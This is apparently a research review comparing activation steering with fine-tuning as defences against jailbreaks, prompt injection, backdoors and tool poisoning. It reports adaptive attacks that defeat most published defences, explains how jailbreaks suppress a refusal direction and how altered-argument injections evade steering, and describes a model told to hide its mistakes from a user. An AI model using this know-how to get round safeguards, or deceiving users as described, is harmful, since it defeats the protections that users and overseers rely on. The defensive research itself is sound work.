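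Weng and colleagues explain that developers derive these vectors mainly from refusals of plainly worded requests, so the vectors don't suit requests in code or cipher. AdaSteer's measurements suggest that steering strength matters too. On Llama, it calculated an average refusal strength of 0.20 for Cipher and 0.08 for GCG, so a fixed strength just sufficient for GCG would be less than half of that required for Cipher.

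BiPO also uses a fixed vector, yet it blocked every Cipher and ReNeLLM prompt in the same test. Jailbreak Antidote's score also depends heavily on the test. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on the same Llama model, it blocked 61 per cent of Cipher prompts. A suitable fixed vector can evidently stop these attacks, including encoded requests, but BiPO's success came with a serious drawback.

### Vectors trained on preferences

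BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation) trains a steering vector by gradient descent on pairs of responses. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, set out its objective. For a jailbreak defence, let y₊ be a refusal and y₋ a harmful answer. Write p_s for a response's probability with steering and p₀ for its probability without:

Δ = log[p_s(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − log[p_s(y₋)/p₀(y₋)]

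If steering raises the refusal's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the harmful answer's from 0.4 to 0.1, Δ is log 4 + log 4, or about 2.8. Training minimises

−log σ(αβΔ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and α is a steering strength drawn at random between −1 and 1. When α is positive, training rewards a larger Δ. When α is negative, it rewards the opposite, so subtracting the finished vector should encourage the other response.

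BiPO had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison by Weng and colleagues, at 1.0 per cent on Llama and 0.3 per cent on Qwen. But with BiPO, Llama answered only 8.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 87 to 16 per cent. BiPO trains a vector to produce refusals but has no gate to restrict them to appropriate cases. Weng and colleagues argue that one direction is enough to make a model refuse, so the vector makes it reject ordinary requests as well as jailbreaks. A weaker setting might have harmed the model less but let more attacks through. Training the vector also took 8,951 seconds, about 80 times as long as FineSteer.

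Wu and colleagues removed the comparison between the steered model and the original from BiPO's objective. They expected this comparison to limit BiPO when the desired behaviour is very unlikely, such as mentioning a famous bridge in an answer about programming. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), trains a vector to add a concept to a model's replies and, when reversed, to suppress it. On Gemma 2 2B, a RePS vector scored 0.76 out of 2 at adding concepts, compared with 0.20 for a BiPO vector. Refusal is already common in chat models, which may be why BiPO was so effective at producing it.

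The next experiment tested suppression under attack. The model had to avoid 20 simple behaviours while the user's prompt told it to ignore its instructions. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the model avoided the behaviour, followed the rest of the request and wrote fluently. On Gemma 3 27B, a written instruction scored 0.28 when placed before the user's prompt and 0.14 when placed after it, while the RePS vector scored 0.73. Without an attack, and on a different set of concepts, the written instruction scored higher than the vector (1.26 against 1.03).

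The attack prompts overrode written instructions much more easily than they overrode the steering vector, but this experiment did not include a fine-tuned defence. Wu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with the same objective, but compared them with vectors only on how well they added concepts, with no attacker. The vector scored higher on Gemma 3 27B (1.27 against 0.98), and LoRA scored higher on Gemma 2 2B (0.80 against 0.76 on one set of concepts). They note that a more thorough search of training settings might improve LoRA's results.

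### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Some fine-tuned defences also act on activations, but only during training. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breakers, a 2024 method that trains a model to interrupt its processing of harmful requests before it can answer. Yu and colleagues reused the circuit breakers training data for their own method, ReFAT.

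ReFAT builds on the finding that a jailbreak has partly the same effect inside the model as removing the refusal direction. Successful prompts from four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks) all moved a harmful request's activations away from refusal along that direction, to a degree well above chance.

Removing a direction takes much less computing than searching for jailbreaks, so ReFAT uses it as a substitute for real attacks during training:

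1. Every four training steps, the software recalculates the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction shifts as the weights change.
2. For a random share of the harmful requests, it removes the direction across the model's layers and trains the model to refuse anyway.
3. It trains the model to refuse the remaining harmful requests and to answer harmless ones, without removing anything.

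The model therefore has to learn other signs that a request is harmful. Yu and colleagues trained it with LoRA on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples, plus 150 from XSTest. The trained model runs without steering.

In tests with 400 harmful requests per model, ReFAT lowered the four attacks' average success rate from 16.6 to 7.8 per cent on Llama 3 8B, from 70.9 to 18.4 per cent on Mistral 7B, and from 34.8 to 9.2 per cent on Gemma 7B. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals. Llama and Gemma answered about as many harmless XSTest questions as before, while the share Mistral answered fell from 92.4 to 88.4 per cent. ReFAT's training data included other XSTest questions, which helped it on this measure.

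Ordinary refusal training serves as a control for ReFAT because it used the same data but left the refusal direction in place. It did not lower attack success on Llama, which was 16.5 per cent, and attack success on Mistral was 41.6 per cent. Fine-tuning a model to refuse is therefore not enough to make it robust, and most of ReFAT's advantage came from training under a simulated attack. This fits the theoretical prediction that the training objective matters more than whether the defence changes weights or activations.

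For every pair of forward and backward passes through the model in ordinary training, ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. R2D2, which trains on jailbreaks found during training, needs 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes, about a thousand times ReFAT's total. (Yu and colleagues give a figure of 1,700, which fits a count of forward passes alone.) R2D2 still let through 27.2 per cent of attacks on Mistral.

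The attacks that still beat ReFAT often got the model to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the refusal direction from more varied requests. Fixed steering vectors have a similar weakness with encoded prompts. A method that depends on an averaged direction may therefore fail on kinds of prompts missing from the examples used to calculate it, even when the final defence is in the weights.

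### Which figures are comparable

The table gives the main results as percentages. Only rows with the same letter are directly comparable, because they come from one test with the same base model, attacks and judges. In test C, an attack counts as successful whenever the model does not refuse.

| Test | Defence | Type | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 55.4 | 94.4 |
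| A | Conditional steering | Steering | 36.6 | 95.0 |
| A | AdaSteer | Steering | 8.1 | 97.9 |
| B: Weng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 50.6 | 92.8 |
| B | AlphaSteer | Steering | 8.7 | 88.0 |
| B | BiPO | Steering | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| B | FineSteer | Steering | 1.9 | 90.6 |
| C: *PatchBench*, Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 68.8 | 97.1 |
| C | AlphaSteer | Steering | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| C | AdaSteer | Steering | 11.5 | 65.3 |
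| D: Yu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | None | – | 16.6 | 97.2 |
| D | Refusal training | Fine-tuning | 16.5 | 96.4 |
| D | ReFAT | Fine-tuning | 7.8 | 97.6 |
| E: Yu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | None | – | 70.9 | 92.4 |
| E | Refusal training | Fine-tuning | 41.6 | 88.4 |
| E | ReFAT | Fine-tuning | 18.4 | 88.4 |

None of the five tests includes both steering and fine-tuning. AdaSteer's 8.1 per cent and ReFAT's 7.8 per cent do not show that the two are equally robust, because ReFAT started from a Llama model that already resisted most of the attacks, while AdaSteer started from one that failed to resist more than half.

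The same base model and attack set can give very different results in different tests. In Zhao and colleagues' test, 8 per cent of AIM prompts jailbroke undefended Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 75 per cent in Weng and colleagues' test. Differences in the prompts, the judge or the model's settings could all contribute.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment that Yu and colleagues ran to check their explanation of jailbreaks. On the same three base models that they later fine-tuned, they replayed prompts from the four attacks that had already worked, and steered the activations back towards refusal:

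x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + c r̂

Here c is the average amount of the refusal direction in the harmful requests before the attacker altered them. If a jailbreak had reduced that amount from 5 to 1, the edit would set it back to 5. The edit greatly reduced attack success on all three models without lowering the quality of their text.

This is strong evidence that the attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, but the conditions favoured steering over ReFAT. The prompts had succeeded against the unsteered model, and nobody had searched for prompts that would jailbreak the steered one. The edit also gives every prompt the refusal level of a harmful request, so without a gate it would probably make the model refuse harmless questions too.

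### What fixed prompts leave out

If a defence blocks all of 100 independent jailbreak attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. This limit applies only to prompts of the same kind as those tested, not to new kinds of attack.

Testing with replayed prompts also tends to overstate how well a defence works. Some jailbreaks depend on details of the model they were made for, so almost any change to that model may stop them from working, even if it doesn't make the model safer. A fair control would be to apply a random change of the same size and count how many prompts still work.

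A fixed list of prompts also does not fully test gates, because it contains no prompts written to keep them closed. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find harmful prompts outside FineSteer's subspace. Fixed prompts also cannot test for weakness to attacks that steer the model's activations. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* reports that AdaSteer failed against such attacks.

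### Steering against a dishonest system prompt

Steering can also counter instructions from whoever sets up the model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a role in which it had made a serious mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A malicious system prompt told the model to hide the mistake when the affected user asked about it.

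They trained a linear classifier on 50 pairs of honest and dishonest replies, which gave them a direction and a boundary between the two. Their projection-aware methods measure each token's position along the direction and change only those on the dishonest side. One moves every such token to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary, so tokens further on the wrong side move further:

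x′ = x + 2α·ReLU(m − v̂·x)·v̂

Here v̂ is the direction, m is the boundary and α is the strength. Suppose the boundary is 2, the target is 6 and α is 1. The target rule moves tokens at 1 and −3 to 6, while the mirror rule moves them to 3 and 7 respectively. Both rules leave a token at 5 where it is. An adapter with a single ReLU could compute the mirror rule exactly, but could only approximate the target rule, because the target rule jumps at the boundary.

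On 112 test scenarios, the malicious prompt cut the model's honesty score from 93 to 24 out of 100. The target rule raised it to 77, a constant vector to 75 and the mirror rule to 62. The researchers chose the layer and strength that did best on these same scenarios, so the steered scores are somewhat inflated. Steering only the tokens of the reply raised the score to at most 42, which means much of the effect depended on changing how the model processed the prompt.

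The constant vector reduced performance on three tests of general ability, and the mirror rule preserved performance best. The target rule reduced performance somewhat on Llama because many activations from neutral text lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the rule corrected tokens that had nothing to do with lying.

The same honesty direction worked in different situations. On MASK, an established honesty benchmark, the target rule raised Llama's score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made another copy of Llama less honest, and the rule raised that copy's score from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent, even though the direction came from the original model. An operator may therefore be able to keep steering a model after a customer fine-tunes it, at least if the customer isn't trying to defeat the steering.

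Herbster and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned defence. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning improved honesty more than steering did, and they attribute steering's weak results there largely to the data used to compute the vector and the choice of layer. This explanation is reasonable, but only a direct comparison could confirm it.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights, mostly without success.

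One experiment used a single direction built from six general questions that Anthropic researchers had used to detect models with hidden behaviour. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Some of the damage appeared only in written answers, so multiple-choice tests could miss it.

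A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not normally know the trigger, and finding it is hard. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark on which some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor. Developers of jailbreak defences do not have this problem, because they can easily collect requests that the model should refuse and calculate a direction from them.

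## Experiments: prompt injection and attackers who know the defence

Steering and fine-tuning did about equally well against prompt injection on the one model where both were tested against the same adaptive attacker. Fine-tuning did better against injections that change a detail of an action the user asked for. Most other steering defences against prompt injection have been tested only against fixed attacks, and good results in such tests have often proved misleading.

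### Published defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

The fine-tuned defences failed too. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in text that comes from tools, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark, and the adapted attack raised this to 96 per cent. In AgentDojo, a model uses tools for tasks such as handling messages and payments, and some of the text it reads contains injected instructions. StruQ, another fine-tuned defence, failed in every case the researchers tried. Attacks on circuit breakers, the jailbreak defence whose training data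 ReFAT reuses, succeeded 100 per cent of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

Separate detectors, which scan text for signs of an attack, did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent. Knowing the defence also helped the attacker. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its tool calls, let through 76 per cent of attacks when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95 per cent when the attacker did.

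On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against people.

None of the twelve was a steering defence, so the study does not show whether steering would have done better.

### How CounterSteer finds its direction

CounterSteer, which subtracts a fixed vector from every token of tool output, has faced a wider range of adaptive attacks than the other steering defences in this section. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, calculates the vector separately for each model in five steps:

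1. Run the model on many texts that contain an injected instruction. Vary how much authority the instruction claims, whose voice it uses, what it asks for, and whether the surrounding context tells the model to obey it. Record the activations over the injected text, and subtract group averages so that a document's topic does not affect the result.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for injections that the model resisted from the average for injections that it followed.
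3. Rank the resulting directions. A good direction comes out much the same when calculated from separate parts of the data. It also distinguishes followed injections from resisted ones at a level of claimed authority that the calculation left out.
4. Steer the model with the direction on new texts. Subtracting the direction must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more, without damaging its ability to act.
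5. Recalculate the direction from the full data, and find a strength that stops attacks while keeping the model useful.

The fourth step matters because a direction can reveal an attack without affecting what the model does. One candidate separated attacks cleanly from other text, but steering with it barely changed the attack success rate, from 30.3 to 29.9 per cent. By contrast, adding the chosen direction to Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of injections the model followed from 13.5 to 55.8 per cent. Russinovich could not test for an increase on Gemma 4 31B because the unsteered model already followed every injection in the test.

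For each token of tool output, the edit is

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd̂)/‖h − ασd̂‖

Here h is the activation, d̂ is the direction scaled to length one, σ is the spread of activations along that direction in the data from the first step, and α is the strength. The edit subtracts the vector and then restores the activation's original length. As with other rescaled edits, no linear layer can reproduce this edit exactly.

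The software applies the edit at three layers while the model reads the tool output. It does not edit the user's prompt or the tokens the model writes, although the edited text influences those tokens through attention.

A steered model could resist attacks simply by doing nothing, so Russinovich rejects any setting that makes the model fail to act more often than the unsteered model does when nobody attacks it. Where the unsteered model never failed to act, this comparison is impossible, so he reports the steered model's rate instead, which was at most 5.8 per cent. His searches for a steering strength also required the model to keep a minimum share of its normal performance on harmless tasks, which ranged from 65 to 90 per cent depending on the search.

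### Results on five models

The table gives attack success in per cent. The held-out attacks are injections in web pages and tool logs that Russinovich did not use to develop the defence, and a range covers the different kinds of attack. The AgentDojo results come from the same 180 cases for every model. The last column gives the harmless tasks the steered model completed, as a percentage of those the unsteered model completed.

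| Model | Held-out attacks, unsteered | Held-out attacks, steered | AgentDojo, unsteered | AgentDojo, steered | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 4 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98 | 0–14 | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100 | 0–17 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87–96 | 0–4 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 81 | 2 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 |

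Llama 3.1 8B is a weak test of usefulness, because even without steering it completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks. The figure of 94.4 per cent for gpt-oss-20b includes otherwise correct answers that the benchmark rejected because they contained unusual space and dash characters. Without those answers, the figure is 85.2 per cent.

On gpt-oss-20b, all 14 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against the steered model were among the 36 cases where the user had told the model to follow instructions in a document. The steered model resisted the attack in all 141 other valid cases, while the unsteered model failed in 39 per cent of them. Russinovich chose this division after seeing the failures, but he used only the user's prompt to assign cases to the two groups. He regards delegated authority as outside the defence's scope because a model that obeys such a document is doing what the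 user said, but it is still a practical problem for a user whose document contains an attack.

Comparing the fitted direction with random ones tests whether the attacks fail only because a large push disrupts them. In one test, attack success was 2.6 per cent with the fitted direction and 19.1 per cent with a random one of the same size, but the test included too few random directions for the difference to be statistically significant. In an earlier AgentDojo run, two random directions reduced performance on harmless tasks by 21.8 and 27.3 points, compared with 14.5 points for the fitted direction. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the size of the push, so a better direction might not reduce it.

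The edit can also impair the model's reasoning about what it reads. Russinovich put exam questions inside tool output and steered gpt-oss-20b as usual. The model's score on school maths problems stayed at 91.2 per cent, but its score fell from 81.0 to 70.2 per cent on MMLU and from 67.2 to 52.0 per cent on a test of following detailed instructions. When the same questions were in an ordinary prompt, the defence did not change the scores, because there was no tool output to steer.

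Keeping test data separate proved important. During development, a modified version of the defence let through 6.3 per cent of one class of attack, compared with 12.6 per cent for the standard version. On held-out data, the modified version let through 16.7 per cent and the standard version 4.2 per cent, so Russinovich rejected the modification.

### Adaptive attacks on CounterSteer and its rivals

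AutoDojo is an automated attacker that revises its injections according to how the defended model responds. Russinovich ran it for six rounds against CounterSteer and several other defences:

- SecAlign, a fine-tuned defence, trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions.
- AGRI detects injections from the model's activations, then inserts a warning into the model's reasoning.
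- CachePrune deletes parts of the model's internal record of the tool output, without using a detector.
- PIGuard and PromptGuard 2 are detectors that delete suspicious text before the model reads it.

The attack columns show AutoDojo's success rate in per cent. The last column shows the number of harmless tasks completed, as a percentage of the undefended model's total. A dash marks a test that Russinovich did not run.

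| Defence | Attacks on gpt-oss-20b | Attacks on Qwen3-30B | Harmless tasks, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| CounterSteer | 17.5 | 18.8 | 90.6 |
| SecAlign | 16.0 | – | 90.4 |
| AGRI | 14.3 | 41.1 | 78.0 |
| CachePrune | 30.5 | 55.8 | 88.7 |
| PIGuard | 16.6 | 36.0 | 58.2 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 52.7 | 67.0 | 100.0 |

CounterSteer cut the attacker's success rate to about a quarter on both models, but on Llama 3.1 8B it lowered the rate only from 37.7 to 30.7 per cent. Its 90.6 per cent on harmless tasks and the 94.4 per cent above come from separate runs.

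Adapting to CounterSteer helped the attacker little on gpt-oss-20b. AutoDojo's starting texts succeeded 14.7 per cent of the time, and six rounds of revision added only 2.8 percentage points. This could mean that the defence is hard to get around or that six rounds are too few, and nobody has tested a longer attack.

Russinovich also replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest that drew 461,640 attempts to attack an email assistant. He took the 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded and ran them as 2,052 test cases on gpt-oss-20b. The undefended model failed in 128 cases and the steered model in none. The attacks were fixed and had been written for other models, which is why so few worked even without a defence.

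The test that looks hardest gave the attacker the exact steering vector, and 2 of 52 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent. The attack may also have been weak, since its optimised injections succeeded 22 times out of 52 on the undefended model, fewer than the 26 for ordinary injections. Russinovich considers the equivalent test on Qwen3-30B inconclusive, and he did not run adaptive attacks on Gemma 4 31B or GLM-4.5-Air.

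No human attackers have tried to beat CounterSteer while it was running. This is the largest gap in the evidence for the defence, because people succeeded in every scenario where Nasr and colleagues compared them with automated search.

### CounterSteer compared with SecAlign

Russinovich trained his own version of SecAlign on gpt-oss-20b as a rank-32 LoRA, using direct preference optimisation on 8,640 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. He took the training samples from the same part of the data that he used to find the steering direction, so neither defence was built from better data.

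| Test on gpt-oss-20b | No defence | CounterSteer | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeed, out of 180 | 62 | 12 | 9 |
| Held-out attacks that trigger the attacker's own action | 70.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Held-out attacks that alter an argument | 64.7% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Cases broken by a search, attacker's own action, out of 18 | not tested | 3 | 0 |
| Cases broken by a search, altered argument, out of 18 | 18 | 13 | 1 |

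Russinovich ran this AgentDojo comparison with a shorter limit on answers than in his main tests, so its figures differ from the earlier ones. The gap between 12 and 9 successful attacks is too small to rank the defences. Every successful attack against either defence came from a task in which the user had told the model to follow a document.

The defences differ most clearly against attacks that alter an argument (a value that the model passes to a tool, such as the recipient of an email). The model performs the action that the user wanted but with a value chosen by the attacker. For each of 18 cases, Russinovich searched through 24 wordings of the injection and counted the case as broken if any wording worked. Of the individual attempts, 30.3 per cent succeeded against CounterSteer, compared with 70.8 per cent against the undefended model and 0.2 per cent against SecAlign. About 60 per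 cent succeeded against the other run-time defences in this test, CachePrune and a method that marks tool text in the prompt.

SecAlign's advantage has a limit because, as Russinovich points out, its training data included the same kinds of wording as the search. The steering direction also came largely from such wordings, so this overlap does not obviously explain the difference between the two defences. However, it leaves open how SecAlign would cope with new wordings. Meta SecAlign, a related model, failed badly when Nasr and colleagues attacked it with their own search, although they used a different model and benchmark.

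SecAlign also affected harmless tasks. With the longer answer limit, the model failed six of them without any attack, and in two of these it refused legitimate instructions from a tool. The two defences kept about the same share of harmless tasks overall, so a developer would have reason to choose fine-tuning if they care about altered arguments, or steering if they need to leave the weights alone.

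This is a single comparison on one model, and Russinovich both designed CounterSteer and trained the defence it was compared with. He reports that the other defence did better on the attacks where CounterSteer is weakest, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but an independent team should repeat the test.

### Why altered arguments get past the steering vector

Whether the model adopts the attacker's value seems to be determined too late for CounterSteer to intervene. Russinovich trained linear probes to predict this from the activations. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), probes on the injected text scored only 0.53, while probes at the point where the model writes the argument scored 0.82 to 0.90.

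The model often quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then acts on it. CounterSteer edits activations over the tool output but not over the reasoning, so it never edits the activations where the decision to follow the injection becomes visible.

Russinovich therefore tried steering while the model was writing, at the greatest strength that left the model's abilities intact. The attack succeeded in 4 of 65 held-out cases with this steering and 5 of 65 without it. Against the search through 24 wordings, the combined defence failed in 11 of 18 cases instead of 13.

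Training can change how the model reasons as well as how it reads, which may be why SecAlign performs better. However, the failure of this one constant edit does not show that all steering would fail. Russinovich did not test whether a trained edit, or one that varied with the activation, could stop the model from adopting the attacker's value.

### Steering against role confusion

One explanation for prompt injection is role confusion, in which a model treats text from a tool as if the user wrote it. If role confusion were the cause in every model, a developer could find the direction in the model's activations that separates user text from tool text, and steer the activations for injected text towards the tool side.

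Russinovich's results support this idea for one model but not for another. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the role direction changed how often attacks succeeded, and the deployed vector includes a small amount of that direction. On Qwen3-30B, steering along the role direction at a comparable strength had no effect, but steering along the direction that CounterSteer derived from the model's behaviour did. This null result shows that role steering is not a general defence. He has no clear result for the other three models.

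Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap between reading a role and changing what the model does. Their probes could detect whether a model was treating a command as an instruction or as data, scoring about 0.92 on the same scale even when the test reversed the link between role and formatting. They also took pairs of runs of Qwen 2.5 7B that called for different tools and copied only the role component of the activation from one run to the other. This changed 82 to 98 per cent of the model's choices at layers 18 to 22 but none at layers 8 to 16, where the probes could already read the role.

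The same researchers tested a steering edit that acts only on activations above a normal level:

h′ = h − λ·max(0, h·d − μ)·d

Here d is the direction, μ is the average position of harmless prompts along d, and λ is the strength. If μ is 2 and λ is 3, an activation at 4 moves to −2, while one at 1 doesn't move. An adapter with a single ReLU could compute the same edit.

On a controlled set of injections, the edit reduced attack success on Qwen 2.5 7B from 46 to 26 per cent without affecting accuracy on harmless tasks. The effect on a smaller Qwen model was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test with six tools, the edit reduced the use of malicious arguments from 88.2 to 12.4 per cent, while accuracy on harmless arguments fell from 92.5 to 91.2 per cent.

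The last result may be compatible with CounterSteer's trouble with altered arguments, because CounterSteer also stopped most fixed attacks of this kind and failed only when the attacker searched for wordings that worked. Yu and colleagues used fixed attacks unless they stated otherwise, so their edit may have the same weakness. They also found that directions fitted to one source of text, such as tool output, worked poorly on another, such as stored memory. A developer would therefore need to test a steering vector on each source that the model reads.

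### ALICE, a fine-tuned defence that targets activations

*Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* introduces ALICE, a LoRA adapter trained on pairs of agent runs that differ only in whether they contain an injected instruction. Training pulls the activations from the attacked run towards those from the harmless run, so the model should ignore the injection and continue with the user's task.

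On Llama 3.3 70B, ALICE reduced average attack success from 14.04 to 0.31 per cent over 13 attacks and four groups of AgentDojo tasks. Under attack, the model completed 41.7 per cent of users' tasks with ALICE and 43.9 per cent without it. Task completion dropped more when there was no attack, from 59.9 to 53.6 per cent, according to *ALICE adapters*, memo-ozdincer's download page for the adapters.

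ALICE is fine-tuning, because training produces a fixed change to the model's weights. It changes matrices in the attention and MLP parts of layers 30 to 55 and, unlike CounterSteer, needs no edits while the model runs. It resembles steering only in its training objective, which concerns activations instead of output text. It does not fit even Ostermann and colleagues' broader definition of steering, because it does not edit activations directly.

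A more useful distinction for security is that ALICE, unlike CounterSteer, cannot use the serving software's record of which tokens came from a tool, so its weights have to respond differently to injected and legitimate instructions. The published results cover a fixed set of attacks and do not show how easily an attacker could exploit this reliance on its weights.

The training objective can also affect usefulness in ways that tests on harmless tasks miss. Ozdincer, Simko and colleagues (2026), in *ODILE*, describe a sister LoRA that refuses injected instructions. On the same model, it lowered attack success from 14.04 to 0.01 per cent and left performance on harmless tasks almost unchanged, at 59.8 per cent. However, the ALICE page describes the sister LoRA's usefulness under attack as collapsed and recommends ALICE instead. Refusing stops the attack but may leave the user's task unfinished.

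Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested a related kind of fine-tuning on five reasoning models. It trains a model to behave identically on a clean prompt and an adversarial rewrite of it. One version compares the model's outputs on the two prompts, and another compares its activations. The activation version was competitive with other trained defences against prompt injection, and it needs only pairs of clean and altered prompts for training.

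These methods, like ReFAT, use activations to train a defence into the weights, so developers can get the benefits of working with activations without steering the model at run time.

### Gated defences against injection

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICON*, steer the model's attention only when a detector finds signs of an attack. When a model generates a token, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. Successful injections tend to concentrate this weight on a few injected tokens, and ICON measures the concentration with a score:

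F = 1 + (1/log N) · Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

Here N is the number of earlier tokens and aⱼ is the weight on token j. With four tokens, the score is 0 if each gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 if two get 0.5 each, and 1 if one gets all the weight. ICON averages these scores over the generated tokens and uses them to choose which attention heads to monitor. It trains its detector on related measures. When the detector finds an attack, ICON reduces attention to the injected text and increases attention to the user's task.

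Wang and colleagues report that ICON cut attack success to 0.4 per cent, with over 50 per cent more tasks completed than with other defences. They argue that fine-tuned defences refuse too often, but the fine-tuned model they name in their AgentDojo comparison, Qwen3Guard, is a safety filter, not an agent trained to ignore injections. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how ICON would perform relative to SecAlign or ALICE.

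They call their attacks adaptive because the attacks change to suit the agent's task and its earlier responses. They assume the attacker has no access to the model's internals, and they design the attacks to resemble harmless activity, not to beat ICON's detector specifically. This is a weaker test than using attacks designed with knowledge of how ICON works.

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply gated steering to models that process images, video and audio. They found that directions that make a model follow the user's instructions can overlap with ones that damage its other abilities. ARGUS searches for a direction that avoids this overlap and adjusts the steering strength to the input. A detector determines when to steer, and a filter then checks whether the defence worked. Russinovich tried to include ARGUS in his comparison but could not get a valid measurement. He says that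 neither ICON nor ARGUS reports a test on agents against an attacker who knows the defence.

The only evidence here on how well gates resist an adaptive attacker comes from the AutoDojo test of AGRI and the text detectors. CounterSteer, which has no detector to evade, did much better than AGRI and PIGuard on Qwen3-30B, but all three were about equally resistant on gpt-oss-20b. Most of the successful attacks on AGRI and PIGuard on Qwen3-30B came from AutoDojo's starting texts, before it had adapted. AGRI's detector often worked, but the model followed the injection despite the warning. These failures do not confirm that attackers can easily learn to evade a gate, though six rounds of attack are not enough to rule it out.

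### Poisoned tools and deployed systems

An attacker may also hide instructions in the description of a tool, which tells the model what the tool does. CounterSteer's tests exclude this kind of attack. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* tested three steering methods against it on one model, Qwen3-8B, using the benchmark MCPTox. The first method used a vector calculated from averages, the second filtered such a vector through a sparse autoencoder, and the third used a small network to produce a different edit for each input.

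Both fixed vectors could change the model's resistance substantially, and not simply by making it refuse more. The average vector often reduced the model's attention to the attack. The filtered vector often broke loops in which the model's reasoning kept reinforcing itself, which may help the model resist more attacks without making it better at recognising them. The input-dependent method could produce stronger defences but easily steered too far. The study describes its results as early and recommends reporting performance on harmless inputs and checking how a defence works, alongside measuring its success rate.

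None of these studies measures how well a steering defence protects real users. The nearest evidence on a commercial product is a test in which Nasr and colleagues' attacks bypassed Google's Model Armor, a detector, more than 90 per cent of the time. CounterSteer needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses somebody else's model through an online service cannot add it. Russinovich notes that nobody has measured what share of real attacks falls into the class his defence handles well, so one cannot predict from his tests how much harm it would prevent in use.

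## Experiments: attackers who can alter activations or weights

Most defences of both kinds fail against an attacker who can alter a model's activations, and safeguards trained into the weights seldom survive long if the attacker can train the model further. People already remove refusal from open-weight models, and an audit cited in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) found more than 8,600 public models with modified safety behaviour. A few defences hold up noticeably better, and they differ from the rest mainly in the attacks their developers trained them to withstand.

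### Attacks on activations

In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie assume an attacker who can read and alter activations throughout the model while it runs, but cannot compute gradients. They gave each model 200 harmful requests, and three automated judges scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table shows the average of the three judges' scores.

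| Base model | Defence | Type | Harmfulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | – | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdaSteer | Steering | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | – | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | Fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | Fine-tuning | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | Fine-tuning | 0.35 |

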